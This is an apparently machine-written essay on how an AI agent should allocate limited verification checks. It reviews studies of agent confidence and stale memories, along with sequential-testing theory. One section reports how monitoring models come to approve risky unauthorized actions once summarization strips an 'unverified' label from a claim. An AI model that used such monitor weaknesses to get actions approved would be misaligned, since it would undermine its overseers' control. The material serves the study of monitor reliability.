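If an agent's confidence changes as a run goes on, the step number alone might predict failure just as well. At every step, Lin and colleagues had agents state their chance of completing the task. They compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the step number and was fitted to the outcomes of other runs.

Stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step number. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.562 for the step number, but it was less well calibrated. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked its runs clearly better than the step number did. Those runs averaged under three steps, and the step number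 ranked them no better than chance. But Gemini was overconfident at every step number, and its stated confidence was far less well calibrated than the step number.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the step number predicted whether a run would succeed much better than the model's own forecast did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is because a successful run ends early and a failing one continues until it hits the 50-step limit. The easiest type of task took Qwen 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, but neither model lowered its forecast nearly enough. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's forecasts were 42 percentage points too high on average and Llama's were 83 points too high.

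The step number is a useful control for testing a confidence score, though it doesn't help an agent choose which step to check. If the score performs no better than the step number, any success it has may only reflect how long the run has lasted.

### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a small model that reads the internal activity of a larger one and predicts something about its output. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained probes with fewer than 10 million parameters to predict whether each step of a written solution was correct. The training data came from a model that solved about 10,800 mathematics problems three times each. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself was given the right answer and labeled each step as correct or incorrect. The model's own labels worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1's.

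The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well each method found incorrect steps. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over mathematics, planning and general questions, guessing scored 0.28 and the best token, resampling or self-assessment method scored 0.33. Process reward models scored up to 0.57, and the best probe scored 0.60 although it was hundreds of times smaller. The probe scored slightly below the best reward model on mathematics but above it on subjects the probe hadn't been trained on.

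Training a probe took about four hours on one high-end chip. The paper puts the price of the labels at $200 in one passage and, for those from DeepSeek-R1, at over $2,000 in another. The developer also needs access to the model's internal states, which rules out most closed models, and a probe trained on one model doesn't work on another. Ni and colleagues tested probes only on written reasoning, including plans for trips and meetings, with no tool calls. A probe might detect that the refund agent is unsure how to match payments, but not that the export silently dropped rows, because the model's internal states don't reflect the missing rows.

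### Finding the step that fails

The tests of SAUP and UProp, the re-test by Bouchard and Chauhan, the overconfidence study by Kaddour and colleagues and the comparison with the step number all concern whether whole runs succeed. None tests whether the step with the worst score is the one that went wrong. Ni and colleagues did score individual steps, but they seem to have pooled steps from many solutions. A probe could then do fairly well by detecting which solutions were going wrong, without locating the step where the problem began.

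Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested the two abilities separately on hard mathematics problems with two sizes of Qwen3. They had the model continue each wrong solution several times from many points in it. They defined the failing step as the first one after which no point led to the right answer in more than 10% of continuations.

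One probe predicted whether a solution would end in a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used features of the text, such as how often the model double-checked itself, did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.78. The probe often failed to flag solutions that a single step had ruined. For the larger model, it rated 81% of these solutions as at least as likely to be right as wrong.

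To locate the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the smaller model's solutions and compared it with a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. The rule is a reasonable guess because failing steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through. Although the probe read the whole finished solution, it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging several probes did beat the rule under one of two training set-ups, so the model's internal states probably hold some information about where a solution fails. The labels are also noisy because they are based on 4 to 16 continuations per point, and the probes might score higher with better labels.

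For agents that take actions, the closest evidence comes from the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, where a planner could identify the first step that took the agent further from its goal. At that first mistake, Qwen's stated confidence in its action averaged 86% and Llama's 84%. These figures would help in choosing which step to check only if they were lower than each model's usual confidence. Llama's steps were right about 96% of the time, and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points below the true rate both early and late in its runs, so its usual confidence must have been roughly 84% too. The same arithmetic suggests that Qwen was more confident than usual when it made its first mistake. On these averages, a check on the step with the lowest stated confidence would have been no more likely to fall on the first mistake than a check on a random step.

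## Errors in steps the agent takes as settled

Suppose the refund agent relies on an earlier agent's note that the shop doesn't refund sale items. The shop dropped that policy in February, but nobody updated the note. The agent leaves every double-charged sale item off its list and is 99% confident in that step. It estimates a 20% chance of error in the matching, so it uses its one check there.

The main objection to premise 1 is that an agent checking the steps it doubts won't look for mistakes in the steps it takes as settled. A larger checking budget helps only once the agent has no doubtful steps left to check.

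Confident mistakes seem common enough to matter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of wrong answers given despite such knowledge, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Both papers studied single answers. Lin and colleagues studied agent runs in ALFWorld, where agents were about as confident as usual when they made their first mistake. Only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded after a mistake.

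Sampling the step again may not expose the mistake either. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, resampled the tool calls of two closed models and got the identical call 94% to 96% of the time. Agreement between samples predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62. Scores from a second, open model reached 0.72 to 0.77, though agreement did about as well for models whose samples varied more. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, the first model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, and another model's verdict had one of 0.825. So a second model can catch some mistakes that the agent makes with high confidence. But it reads the same context as the agent, so it will probably also accept the note about sale items if the note is in that context.

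### A prohibition that agents rarely checked

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how agents treat an outdated memory. The agent chooses marketing experiments for an invented software company. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions, each linked to the archived record it summarizes, and may open two of those records before it acts. According to one memory, a discount brought in many new customers but hurt renewals, and the company shouldn't repeat it.

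In half the scenarios, a later record withdraws this prohibition. The drop in renewals was an analysis error, and the company now approves discounts in response to price competition. The memory still has the old text, so the agent learns of the change only if it opens the record behind that memory. Three days later, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent must decide with no checks left. Nakayashiki counted a decision as correct if it followed the current record.

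The test covered 1,800 runs of six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The models opened the record behind the prohibition in 20% of runs. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the prohibition with neutral text, they opened the same record in 67%. Picking two of the six records at random would have reached it in 33% of runs, so stating the prohibition made the agents open that record less often than chance.

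When the prohibition was out of date and the agents chose their own checks, they followed it in 116 of 150 runs, or 77%. They did so almost entirely because they hadn't opened the record. All 32 agents that opened it decided correctly, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the agent's two checks to this record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points with the same number of checks.

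### Controls, replications and larger budgets

Two controls suggest that the agent acted on the redirected record because of what it contained, not merely because it arrived unrequested and at the top of the list. When the record confirmed the prohibition, redirecting the check barely changed the decisions (149 of 150 were correct without it and all 150 with it). In a later experiment, Nakayashiki delivered an irrelevant record in the same way. It raised correct decisions by 7 points, which could be chance, while the relevant record raised them by 81.

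The effect also held with new wording (73 points) and in a new scenario about choosing a supplier (61 points). Nakayashiki later noticed that the supplier scenario contradicted itself, because the current contract expired in three days and the new supplier needed six weeks to start. With the contradiction fixed, the gain was 73 points. Ten further models, nine of them from organizations new to the study, gained 62 points on average. Models that had overlooked the record more often gained more. Grok 4.6 missed it in only 12% of runs and gained 12 points, while gpt-oss-120b always missed it and gained 100.

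Nakayashiki also varied how many records the original six models could open:

| Records the agent may open | Agent opens the prohibition's record | Random choice would open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

When the agents could open four records, redirecting a check added only 11 points, so they were leaving the prohibition until late rather than avoiding it altogether. That is harmless for an agent that can open four records out of six, but an agent with hundreds of notes and ten checks would never reach the prohibition.

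### Why the agents looked elsewhere

The agents may have checked only what their current plan relied on, rather than trusting a memory because it sounded settled. When they chose their checks, none of the agents facing the outdated prohibition intended to offer the discount, so the record of the prohibition would have seemed irrelevant. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent explained that it was verifying the two memories whose methods it planned to combine.

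The plan strongly influences what agents check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, gave agents a single check and described two possible plans, with one character marking which was active. In the version where the memory mentioned only the discount's benefits, agents opened the discount's record in 88% of runs when the discount plan was active and in 10% when the other plan was.

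The original experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the agents gave one overall confidence figure rather than one for each memory. It shows that agents neglect beliefs that look settled, but not that they were sure of the prohibition. It also doesn't test what an agent would have opened if it had ranked the memories by its own uncertainty. The instructions called the inherited memory "generally reliable," which may have discouraged checking.

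An operator could not expect the 74-point gain in practice, because redirecting the check relied on the experimenter knowing which memory was out of date. The scenarios were also constructed, and nobody knows how often real notes become outdated in this way. If most prohibitions still hold, an agent may be right to use its checks elsewhere.

### Telling the agent what to verify first

An operator who doesn't know which memory is wrong can still tell the agent what kind of memory to check. Nakayashiki tested this with a set of memories in which three stated a restriction and one of those three was out of date. The agent had a one-sentence rule to prefer memories that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions." With two checks, agents opened the outdated memory's record in almost every run, up from 10%, and correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

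With the rule, agents were much better at finding restrictions than at picking out the outdated one. Given a single check, they picked the outdated restriction 44% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three at random. It also helped that the outdated restriction concerned the action that later became tempting. With another set of notes, agents following the same rule might use up their checks on restrictions that still held.

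Two other cues did not help. A rule to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory shifted some checks to a different memory whose record had also changed. With the dates shown, the share of agents opening the outdated prohibition's record fell from 19% to 15%, which could be due to chance.

Nakayashiki's follow-up compared ways of writing such a direction when the agent has one check. The direction either gave the target record's identifier or described what to look for: "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take." The table shows how often agents opened the target record.

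| Model | No direction | Identifier | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 3 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Across all six models, the rates were 2%, 56% and 91%. On nine other models, the description led the identifier by only 7 points and failed the superiority test that Nakayashiki had set in advance.

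Some of the results are strange. Adding the identifier to the description cut Opus 5's rate from 40 of 40 to 2 of 40. In a later experiment, Opus 5 followed the combined direction in 1 of 25 runs, and adding "set by the operator; follow it" raised this to 25 of 25. A second check raised it to 24 of 25, and the agent used that check, not the first, on the target. Across 72 generated scenarios, adding the identifier lowered Opus 5's rate from 99% to 58% but raised Haiku 4.5's.

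Better checking usually led to better decisions, but the description led one model to check less. Where a later record had withdrawn the prohibition, the description raised Opus 5's share of correct decisions by 100 points. Claude Fable 5.1 opened the target record in 2 of 25 runs with the description, compared with 12 without any direction, and its share of correct decisions fell by 32 points. An operator would have to test the exact wording on the exact model before relying on it.

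### How doubts get lost between agents

The refund agent's note may have started out as a guess. Perhaps the earlier agent wrote "I think the shop doesn't refund sale items, but I haven't checked," and a summary shortened this to "The shop doesn't refund sale items." The later agent would then have no reason to doubt the note, even if it is good at judging its own uncertainty.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often this happens and how it affects decisions. The test used 40 risky actions, such as issuing a $480 refund, that were acceptable only with proper authorization. A monitoring model read a note saying the action was authorized, then approved or refused the action. In one version, the note was labeled "unverified" and attributed the claim to another agent. Removing both raised approvals from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some other monitors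 approved nearly everything even with the label in place.

Ordinary processing can remove the label that marks a claim as unverified, even without an attacker. Summarizing models dropped the label in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compressed notes for storage dropped it in 36% to 90%. When Hu ran the whole chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, the approval rate for risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. But even with the label, the monitors didn't reliably separate risky requests from safe ones, since they also refused between 47% and 100% of safe requests. After the chain, they refused no safe requests.

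Even when a better summarizer preserved the wording in 98% of cases, monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries often made "authorized" the main statement and added the caveat afterward. An explicit instruction to reject unverified claims worked for two monitors, made a third worse and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing a claim's status in a separate field attached to the claim, but didn't test this. Hu also used mostly small models.

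Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found the same problem in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. In an early conversation, somebody mentions that an employee, Alice, has become an administrator. Alice later loses those rights in a session the agent never sees. Both products stored the promotion as fact, and the agent then approved every request that exceeded her real permissions. When the same conversation included the correction, the agent approved none.

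Kwon also tested which part of the wording mattered. "Alice's clearance is admin" led all five models to grant access wrongly in 81% of requests. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. Naming a user as the source of the unhedged claim made little difference for four of the five models. The agents' doubt about a note therefore depended heavily on its phrasing, which is a poor guide to whether anyone had confirmed it. Casual remarks may be the most likely to lose signs of how well supported they were. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Kwon that these signs were lost in 55% of memory entries drawn from hearsay in conversations, against 7% of entries drawn from business email.

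Telling the agent to distrust its memory made it refer every request to a person, including those where the memory was correct. But when Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory to compare with the memory, all three decided every case correctly. The refund agent could similarly look up the shop's current policy, but it would have to use one of its checks, and nothing in the note gives it a reason to.

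### Reserving some checks for confident steps

One way to answer the objection is to use some of the checks on steps the agent feels sure of, chosen at random or on a schedule. Suppose an agent can make ten perfect checks on a fifty-step plan. It doubts ten steps, each of which fails 20% of the time. It is sure of the other forty, and 39 of them always succeed, but the one that applies the sale-item policy always fails because the policy is outdated. If the agent uses all ten checks on the steps it doubts, it fixes two errors per run on average but never finds the outdated policy.

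If the agent instead reserves one check in five for confident steps picked at random, two of its ten checks go to those steps. The other eight fix 1.6 errors on average, and the two random checks have a 2/40, or 5%, chance of finding the policy error. Within a single run, the agent gives up 0.4 corrected errors to gain 0.05, which is a worse result if all errors do equal harm. Moving a check to a random confident step corrects more errors in the same run only if confident steps fail more often than the doubtful step that loses its check.

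The reserve looks better when the agent repeats the same job and somebody corrects the note once a check exposes the error. On average, the reserve finds the error in the twentieth run, after letting through eight errors in doubtful steps. Each run from then on has one fewer error. If the agent then goes back to spending all ten checks on doubtful steps, it makes up the loss by about run 27. But if the confident error falls on a different step each time, finding one doesn't prevent later ones, and the agent corrects an average of 0.35 fewer errors per run with the reserve than without it.

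*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that serve language models, gives a formula for how many random audits are needed:

N = log η / log(1 − αd).

Here α is the share of items with an error, d is the chance that an audit detects one, and η is the acceptable chance of finding none. In the example, one confident step in forty is wrong, so a 95% chance of finding at least one error takes about 118 audits, or 59 runs. If a check recognizes the error only half the time, the number of audits doubles. If the check only rereads the same note, d is zero and no number of audits will help. The number of audits doesn't depend on the total volume of work, so a shop with a million refunds needs no more than a shop with a thousand.

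Random audits are less useful for measuring how often confident steps fail. *The Verification Tax* (2026) gives the usual margin of error for a failure rate ε after n audits as 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n). With a true rate of 2.5% and 118 audits, the margin is about 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

A schedule can find an error faster than random choice when there are few items to check. If an agent has six inherited notes and checks the source of a different one in each run, it will find an outdated note by the sixth run. If it picks a note at random each time, it has a 33% chance of missing the outdated one in all six runs.

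In Nakayashiki's original experiment, choosing which records to read at random would have worked better than letting the agents choose. Two random records would have included the one for the outdated prohibition a third of the time. Judging by how agents acted on what they read, about 34% of decisions would then have been correct, instead of 23%. In the store with three restrictions, every decision was correct under the rule to check restrictions first. When an operator can guess which kinds of belief go out of date, aiming the reserved checks at those beliefs will probably achieve more than spreading the checks evenly.

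## What a check on one step is worth

Premise 2, that a check is worth most at the least certain step, held in the refund example only because every error did equal harm and every check was perfect. Testing it more generally requires a way to measure how much a check is worth.

Decision theory has a measure of what a check is worth, called the value of information. It is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an agent should question its user, and credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and to Ronald Howard (1966). In his example, Howard asked how much a construction firm bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid.

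### Information that can't change the decision

An agent with beliefs b chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so its position before it learns anything is worth

V(b) = maxₐ E[U(a) | b].

A check returns result y with probability p(y) and changes the agent's beliefs to b_y. The value of the check is the average worth of the new position minus the worth of the old one:

VoI = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

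Suppose the refund agent has a finished list that has an 80% chance of being right. Sending a right list is worth $100 to the shop, sending a wrong one loses $200, and holding the list is worth nothing. Without a check, the agent should send the list, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $40. With a perfect check, it would send the list if it was right and hold it if it was wrong, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $100 = $80. The check is worth the $40 difference, so the agent should make it if it costs less than that.

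Now suppose that sending a wrong list still gains the shop $10, because most of the customers on it are owed money. The agent would send the list whatever the result of the check. Its expected gain is $82 with or without the check, so the check is worth nothing, even though the agent is as uncertain as before.

In general, a check is worth nothing if the same action is best after every possible result, because averaging that action's expected utility over the results just gives its expected utility now. Ignoring the resources the check uses, its value can't be negative for an agent that handles the result sensibly, because the agent can always ignore the result.

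*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* applies this reasoning to the conditions a plan relies on. The value of a report on such a condition depends on how likely the report is to change the plan, and on how good the best plan would be without it. An agent therefore needs to know both how likely the condition is to fail and what else it could do. If the shop has only one source of payment data and the refunds must go out today, learning that the source is unreliable won't help the agent much.

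### A formula for one check

For a single step, the general definition reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent continues with the plan unless a check flags the step. Let f be the chance that the step is faulty, d the chance that the check flags a faulty step, and a the chance that it flags a sound one. Let L be the loss the agent avoids by catching the fault now, minus the resources used for the repair. Let H be the harm of a false alarm, and c the resources used by the check.

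If the step is faulty and the check flags it, the agent saves L. If the step is sound and the check flags it anyway, the agent loses H, perhaps by redoing good work or holding up the refunds. In the other two cases the agent carries on as it would have without the check. The expected value of the check is therefore

f × d × L − (1 − f) × a × H − c.

If steps differ only in f, their probability of failing, this value always rises with f, so premise 2 is right and the check belongs at the least certain step. In most plans, steps also differ in other ways, probably most in the loss L.

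Suppose a false match in the refund plan costs $50 of staff time to fix. If the agent misreads "charged twice", the shop pays $5,000 to customers it never overcharged. The table uses the failure chances from the original example and invented losses for the other three steps.

| Step | Failure chance | Loss from an error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret "charged twice" | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
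| Export the payments | 2% | $50 | $1 |
| Match the duplicates | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| Compute the amounts | 5% | $400 | $20 |
| Send the refunds | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |

If every check is perfect and costs the same, the interpretation deserves the first check, though it is half as likely to fail as the matching. The matching, the least certain step, comes fourth, behind a sending step that fails only 1% of the time. (These chances assume that the earlier steps went right. Multiplying each expected loss by the probability of getting that far would shrink the later ones, but the order would stay the same.)

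The failure chances in this table differ by a factor of 20 and the losses by a factor of 100. When losses vary more than failure chances, the ranking will mostly follow the losses. The agent doesn't need precise figures here. Even if it overestimated the loss from a misreading tenfold, the interpretation would still be the right step to check.

### Weak checks and false alarms

A perfect check of the interpretation may not exist. Suppose the best available check is a reviewing model that costs $2, catches 30% of misreadings, and wrongly objects to 10% of correct readings. Each wrong objection causes a delay that costs $100. This check is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $5,000 − 0.9 × 0.1 × $100 − $2 = $139.

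Checking the matching is easier. Suppose that check also costs $2, catches 90% of false matches, and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct matches, with each false alarm costing $10. It is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $50 − 0.8 × 0.05 × $10 − $2 = $6.60. The weak check on the costlier step is worth about twenty times as much, and it would remain the better choice as long as it caught more than about 3.5% of misreadings.

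But if the reviewer shares the agent's misreadings, the first term is zero and the check is worth −$11. So a high expected loss is a reason to look for a check that works on that step, but it doesn't make a useless check worth buying.

False alarms matter most at steps that rarely fail. Suppose a $2 check on the sending step catches 90% of faults and flags 5% of sound steps, and each false alarm costs $100. About 85% of its alarms will be false. The check is still worth about $38, because each real fault it catches saves $5,000. If a sending error cost only $50, a sensible agent would ignore the alarms, and the $2 would be wasted. An operator therefore can't judge a check by its share of false alarms alone.

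### Redoing a step without checking it

The formula compares a check with carrying on, but the agent may also be able to redo the step without checking it. Suppose that repeating the matching costs $5 and always fixes it, and that a perfect check costs $1. At a 20% failure chance, carrying on has an expected cost of $10 and redoing the step costs $5. Checking costs $1 plus a 20% chance of needing the $5 repeat, or $2 on average. The check is worth $3 because it saves that much compared with redoing the step, the cheaper of the two alternatives.

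At a 90% failure chance, checking would cost $5.50 on average and redoing the step still only $5. The agent should then redo the matching without looking. In general, if L is the loss avoided by redoing a faulty step and r is the cost of redoing it, a perfect check is worth

min(f × L, (1 − f) × r) − c.

The first quantity in the brackets rises with f and the second falls. A check is worth most when the two are equal, at f = r/(L + r). At that failure chance, carrying on and redoing the work would be equally good choices without a check. In this example L is $45 and r is $5, so the peak is at a failure chance of 10%. With these costs, a check is worth $3.50 on a step with a 10% failure chance and $3 on one with a 20% chance. The least certain step is therefore not always the best one to check, even when all steps have the same stakes.

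Redoing a step blindly only makes sense when the repeat is likely to fix the problem. A second try may fix an export that dropped some rows, but it probably won't fix a misread instruction.

### A case where the rule is provably right

Checking the least certain step first is optimal in a well-known problem, provided all checks take equal effort. In this problem, any faulty step ruins the plan, and the agent wants to know whether the whole plan is sound. It checks the steps one at a time and stops at the first fault. Every check is perfect, and the steps fail independently. If step i has failure chance fᵢ and checking it takes effort cᵢ, the agent minimizes expected effort by checking the steps in descending order of fᵢ/cᵢ.

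To see why, number the steps in the order in which the agent checks them. It always pays for the first check, pays for the second only if the first step was sound, and so on, so the expected cost is

C = c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)c₃ + …

Now take two neighboring checks, i and j, and let P be the probability that the agent gets as far as this pair. Checking i first costs P[cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ)cⱼ] on average, and checking j first costs P[cⱼ + (1 − fⱼ)cᵢ]. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

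P(fᵢcⱼ − fⱼcᵢ),

which is positive exactly when fᵢ/cᵢ is greater than fⱼ/cⱼ. So the check with the higher ratio should go first. Swapping the two has no effect on the cost of any other check. The earlier checks have already happened, and the agent reaches the later ones only if both steps are sound, which has probability (1 − fᵢ)(1 − fⱼ) in either order. Any sequence that isn't in descending order of the ratio contains a neighboring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair never raises the cost. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the descending order, so no other order can be cheaper.

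When all checks take the same effort, the rule becomes "check the least certain step first". For the refund plan, this order needs 3.87 checks on average, compared with 4.16 when following the plan's order and 4.71 when starting with the most certain step. The saving is small partly because a sound plan needs all five checks in any order.

The problem came from factory inspection. According to Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, Price posed it formally in 1959 for items that had to pass a series of independent tests. Price compared every possible order, of which there are 120 for five tests and over 3.6 million for ten. Mitten then proved that sorting by the ratio gives the best order directly. The review by Ünlüyurt (2025), *Sequential testing problem*, credits this result to Butterworth (1972), in *Some Reliability Fault-Testing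 Models*, but Grieshop's thesis, dated January 1972, already attributes it to Mitten. Butterworth also studied systems that can keep working when some components fail.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem applies to an agent that keeps checking until it finds a fault or runs out of steps. With a fixed budget, checking the step with the highest ratio first can lower the chance of finding a fault. Suppose the agent has $10, checking the matching costs $10, and checking the export costs $0.50. The ratios are 2% per dollar for the matching and 4% per dollar for the export, so the agent checks the export first. That leaves $9.50, which is too little to check the matching, so the agent's chance of finding a fault is 2% instead of 20%.

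If the agent repairs each fault and continues instead of stopping, it runs every planned check, so their order doesn't change the total work of checking. The agent only has to decide which checks to leave out. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar study a version of the problem in which failed items can be reworked.

Retries also change the best order. Grieshop describes Miller's model of army training, in which trainees could repeat each course several times before the army dropped them. The best order starts with the course that has the highest chance of final failure per dollar of expected training cost. Suppose the refund agent may attempt the matching three times, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing and costs $1, including its check. The chance that all three fail is 0.8%, and the expected cost is $1.24. If the other steps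 get one attempt at $1 each, the matching moves from first place to last.

Some plans can still work when one part is faulty, as when an agent has three copies of the March export and needs only one good one. According to Ünlüyurt's review, the agent should first test the copy with the highest chance of being good per dollar of testing. If all the tests cost the same, it should start with the copy most likely to be good, which reverses the usual rule of checking the least certain step first. The review also covers systems that need at least k of their n parts to work, for which there are efficient exact solutions. The problem gets harder when a plan nests sets of alternatives and groups of steps that must all work inside one another. A natural method is to test each sub-part completely before moving on. This is optimal for simple combinations, but for deeper ones it can be arbitrarily worse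 than another fixed order.

Independence between steps matters even more. If the matching and the amounts both rely on the same export, a clean result for one should make the agent more confident in the other. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when failures can depend on each other in any way, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. One method never takes more than four times the effort of the best order. Dependence is easy to handle when a run has failed and exactly one step is at fault. The agent should then divide each step's chance of being at fault by the effort of checking it, and check the steps in descending order of the result. It can skip the last check, because if all the other steps are sound, the remaining one must be at fault.

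The exchange proof still works for imperfect checks if fᵢ is replaced by the chance that check i raises an alarm, provided that the alarms are independent and the agent stops at the first one. But the objective would then put a low-effort check that always raises an alarm first, because it would end the process immediately. To fix this flaw, the agent also has to penalize wrong verdicts or require a minimum accuracy. *Sequential diagnosis of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, by Wei, Talla Nobibon and Leus, takes the latter approach and stops testing once the verdict is accurate enough.

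Agents also can't always choose the order of their checks freely. The refund agent can't check its matches before it has an export to match. Ünlüyurt's review describes an efficient exact method for plans in which each check has at most one immediate prerequisite. The problem is again NP-complete if prerequisites are arbitrary, or if the resources a check needs depend on the previous check, as they might for an agent that has to load a large file before it can check anything in it. If a reviewing model charges a fixed fee per request, the agent may do better to send several steps at once. Researchers have methods for choosing such batches that come as close to the optimum as desired, at least when any fault ruins the plan.

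The rule may be less fragile than these results suggest, because they mostly concern how to find the exact optimum, and an agent may do reasonably well with an imperfect order. A larger problem is that the agent has only estimates of each step's chance of failure, and Ünlüyurt notes that few applied papers in this field use real data.

### Where to inspect a production line

In the sequential-testing problem, the work is already done and only the checks cost anything. A working agent also spends money on each step, and every step it takes after a mistake may be wasted. Manufacturers have the same problem. In *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes*, Garey (1972) considers a product, such as a semiconductor device, that goes through a series of unreliable operations, each with a cost and a chance of success. The manufacturer wants to reject a faulty item immediately,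 to avoid paying for further work on it, and has to decide where testing is worthwhile.

A small example shows how this differs from checking the least certain step. Suppose a job has ten steps that cost $1 each and fail 5% of the time, and a final inspection rejects any faulty result. The manufacturer can add one perfect test along the way, which detects any fault so far. A test after step k finds a fault with probability 1 − 0.95^k and saves the cost of the remaining 10 − k steps. The expected saving is

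(1 − 0.95^k) × (10 − k).

The saving from one test is $0.45 after the first step, $1.13 after the fifth and about $0.37 after the ninth. The best place for the test is the middle, even though all ten steps are equally uncertain, because an earlier test has fewer faults to find and a later one has less work left to save. Two tests save the most, $1.49 in total, when they come after the third and sixth steps. The second test adds only $0.36, so it isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

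The same reasoning applies to a coding agent whose finished program has to pass a set of tests. If those tests will catch any fault, an earlier check can only prevent wasted work. It should come once the agent has done enough work for there to be faults to find, but while enough work remains for finding them to save effort. In the refund plan, nothing catches a fault after the money has been sent. A check just before that step would save almost no work, but it could prevent the largest loss.

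When an agent tests all its work so far, rather than a single step, the relevant failure chance is the chance of any fault since the last test. If ten steps each have an independent 2% chance of failing, there is an 18% chance that at least one has a fault. An agent that ranked only individual steps might never check any of them.

### How long to wait before looking again

An agent's surroundings can change while it works, whereas operations researchers usually assume that a faulty item stays faulty until someone finds it. The agent therefore also has to decide when to look again. *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) describes a planner that makes this decision. An agent could observe the world after every action, or carry out the whole plan without observing at all. If observing takes time or other resources, the best policy is likely to lie between these extremes,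 with more frequent observations in some situations than in others.

A year earlier, Hansen and Cohen, in *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*, had worked out a small example. A process drifts at random through five states, numbered 0 to 4, and gets stuck in state 4. Each time step spent there costs 2. The controller can restart the process from state 0 at a cost of 3, and each look at the process costs 1. The best policy is to restart the process whenever the controller finds it in state 4. Otherwise, the controller should wait for a time that depends on what it last saw:

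| State at the last look | Time steps until the next look |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 |

Starting from state 0, this policy has an expected cost of 4.98, compared with 21.06 for looking at every time step (future costs count for 5% less with each step). The controller is always certain of the state right after a look, but its waiting times differ because some states are closer to the costly one. An agent that timed its checks by its current uncertainty alone would not account for how close the costly state is.

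For the refund agent, this suggests checking more often as it gets closer to sending money. Hansen and Cohen report a similar pattern in several problems where a controller had to be more careful in some regions than in others.

The optimal policy is hard to find when the agent can take a series of different actions between looks. Kapoor and Nair (2025), in *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost*, describe the agent's position by the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. The list of actions can be any length, so there are infinitely many positions to plan for. Their algorithm starts from a policy of always looking and searches for sequences of actions taken without looking that lower the expected cost. They also show how to calculate a sensing cost below which the agent should look after every action, even though it is free to skip looks.

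All these models assume that a check reveals the true state. An agent's second query to a database may come close to doing that, but a second opinion from a language model usually doesn't.

### When a stronger check pays

An agent may be able to choose between checks of different quality for the same step. It could run a quick test, for instance, or pay for an independent review. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a rule for this choice in a simple model of agents that pass work along a chain. Each piece of work is either sound or corrupted. A step corrupts its output with probability g. If its input was already corrupted, a check catches this with probability ρ, and otherwise the corruption passes on. If m is the share of corrupted work at one step, the share at the next is

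g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m.

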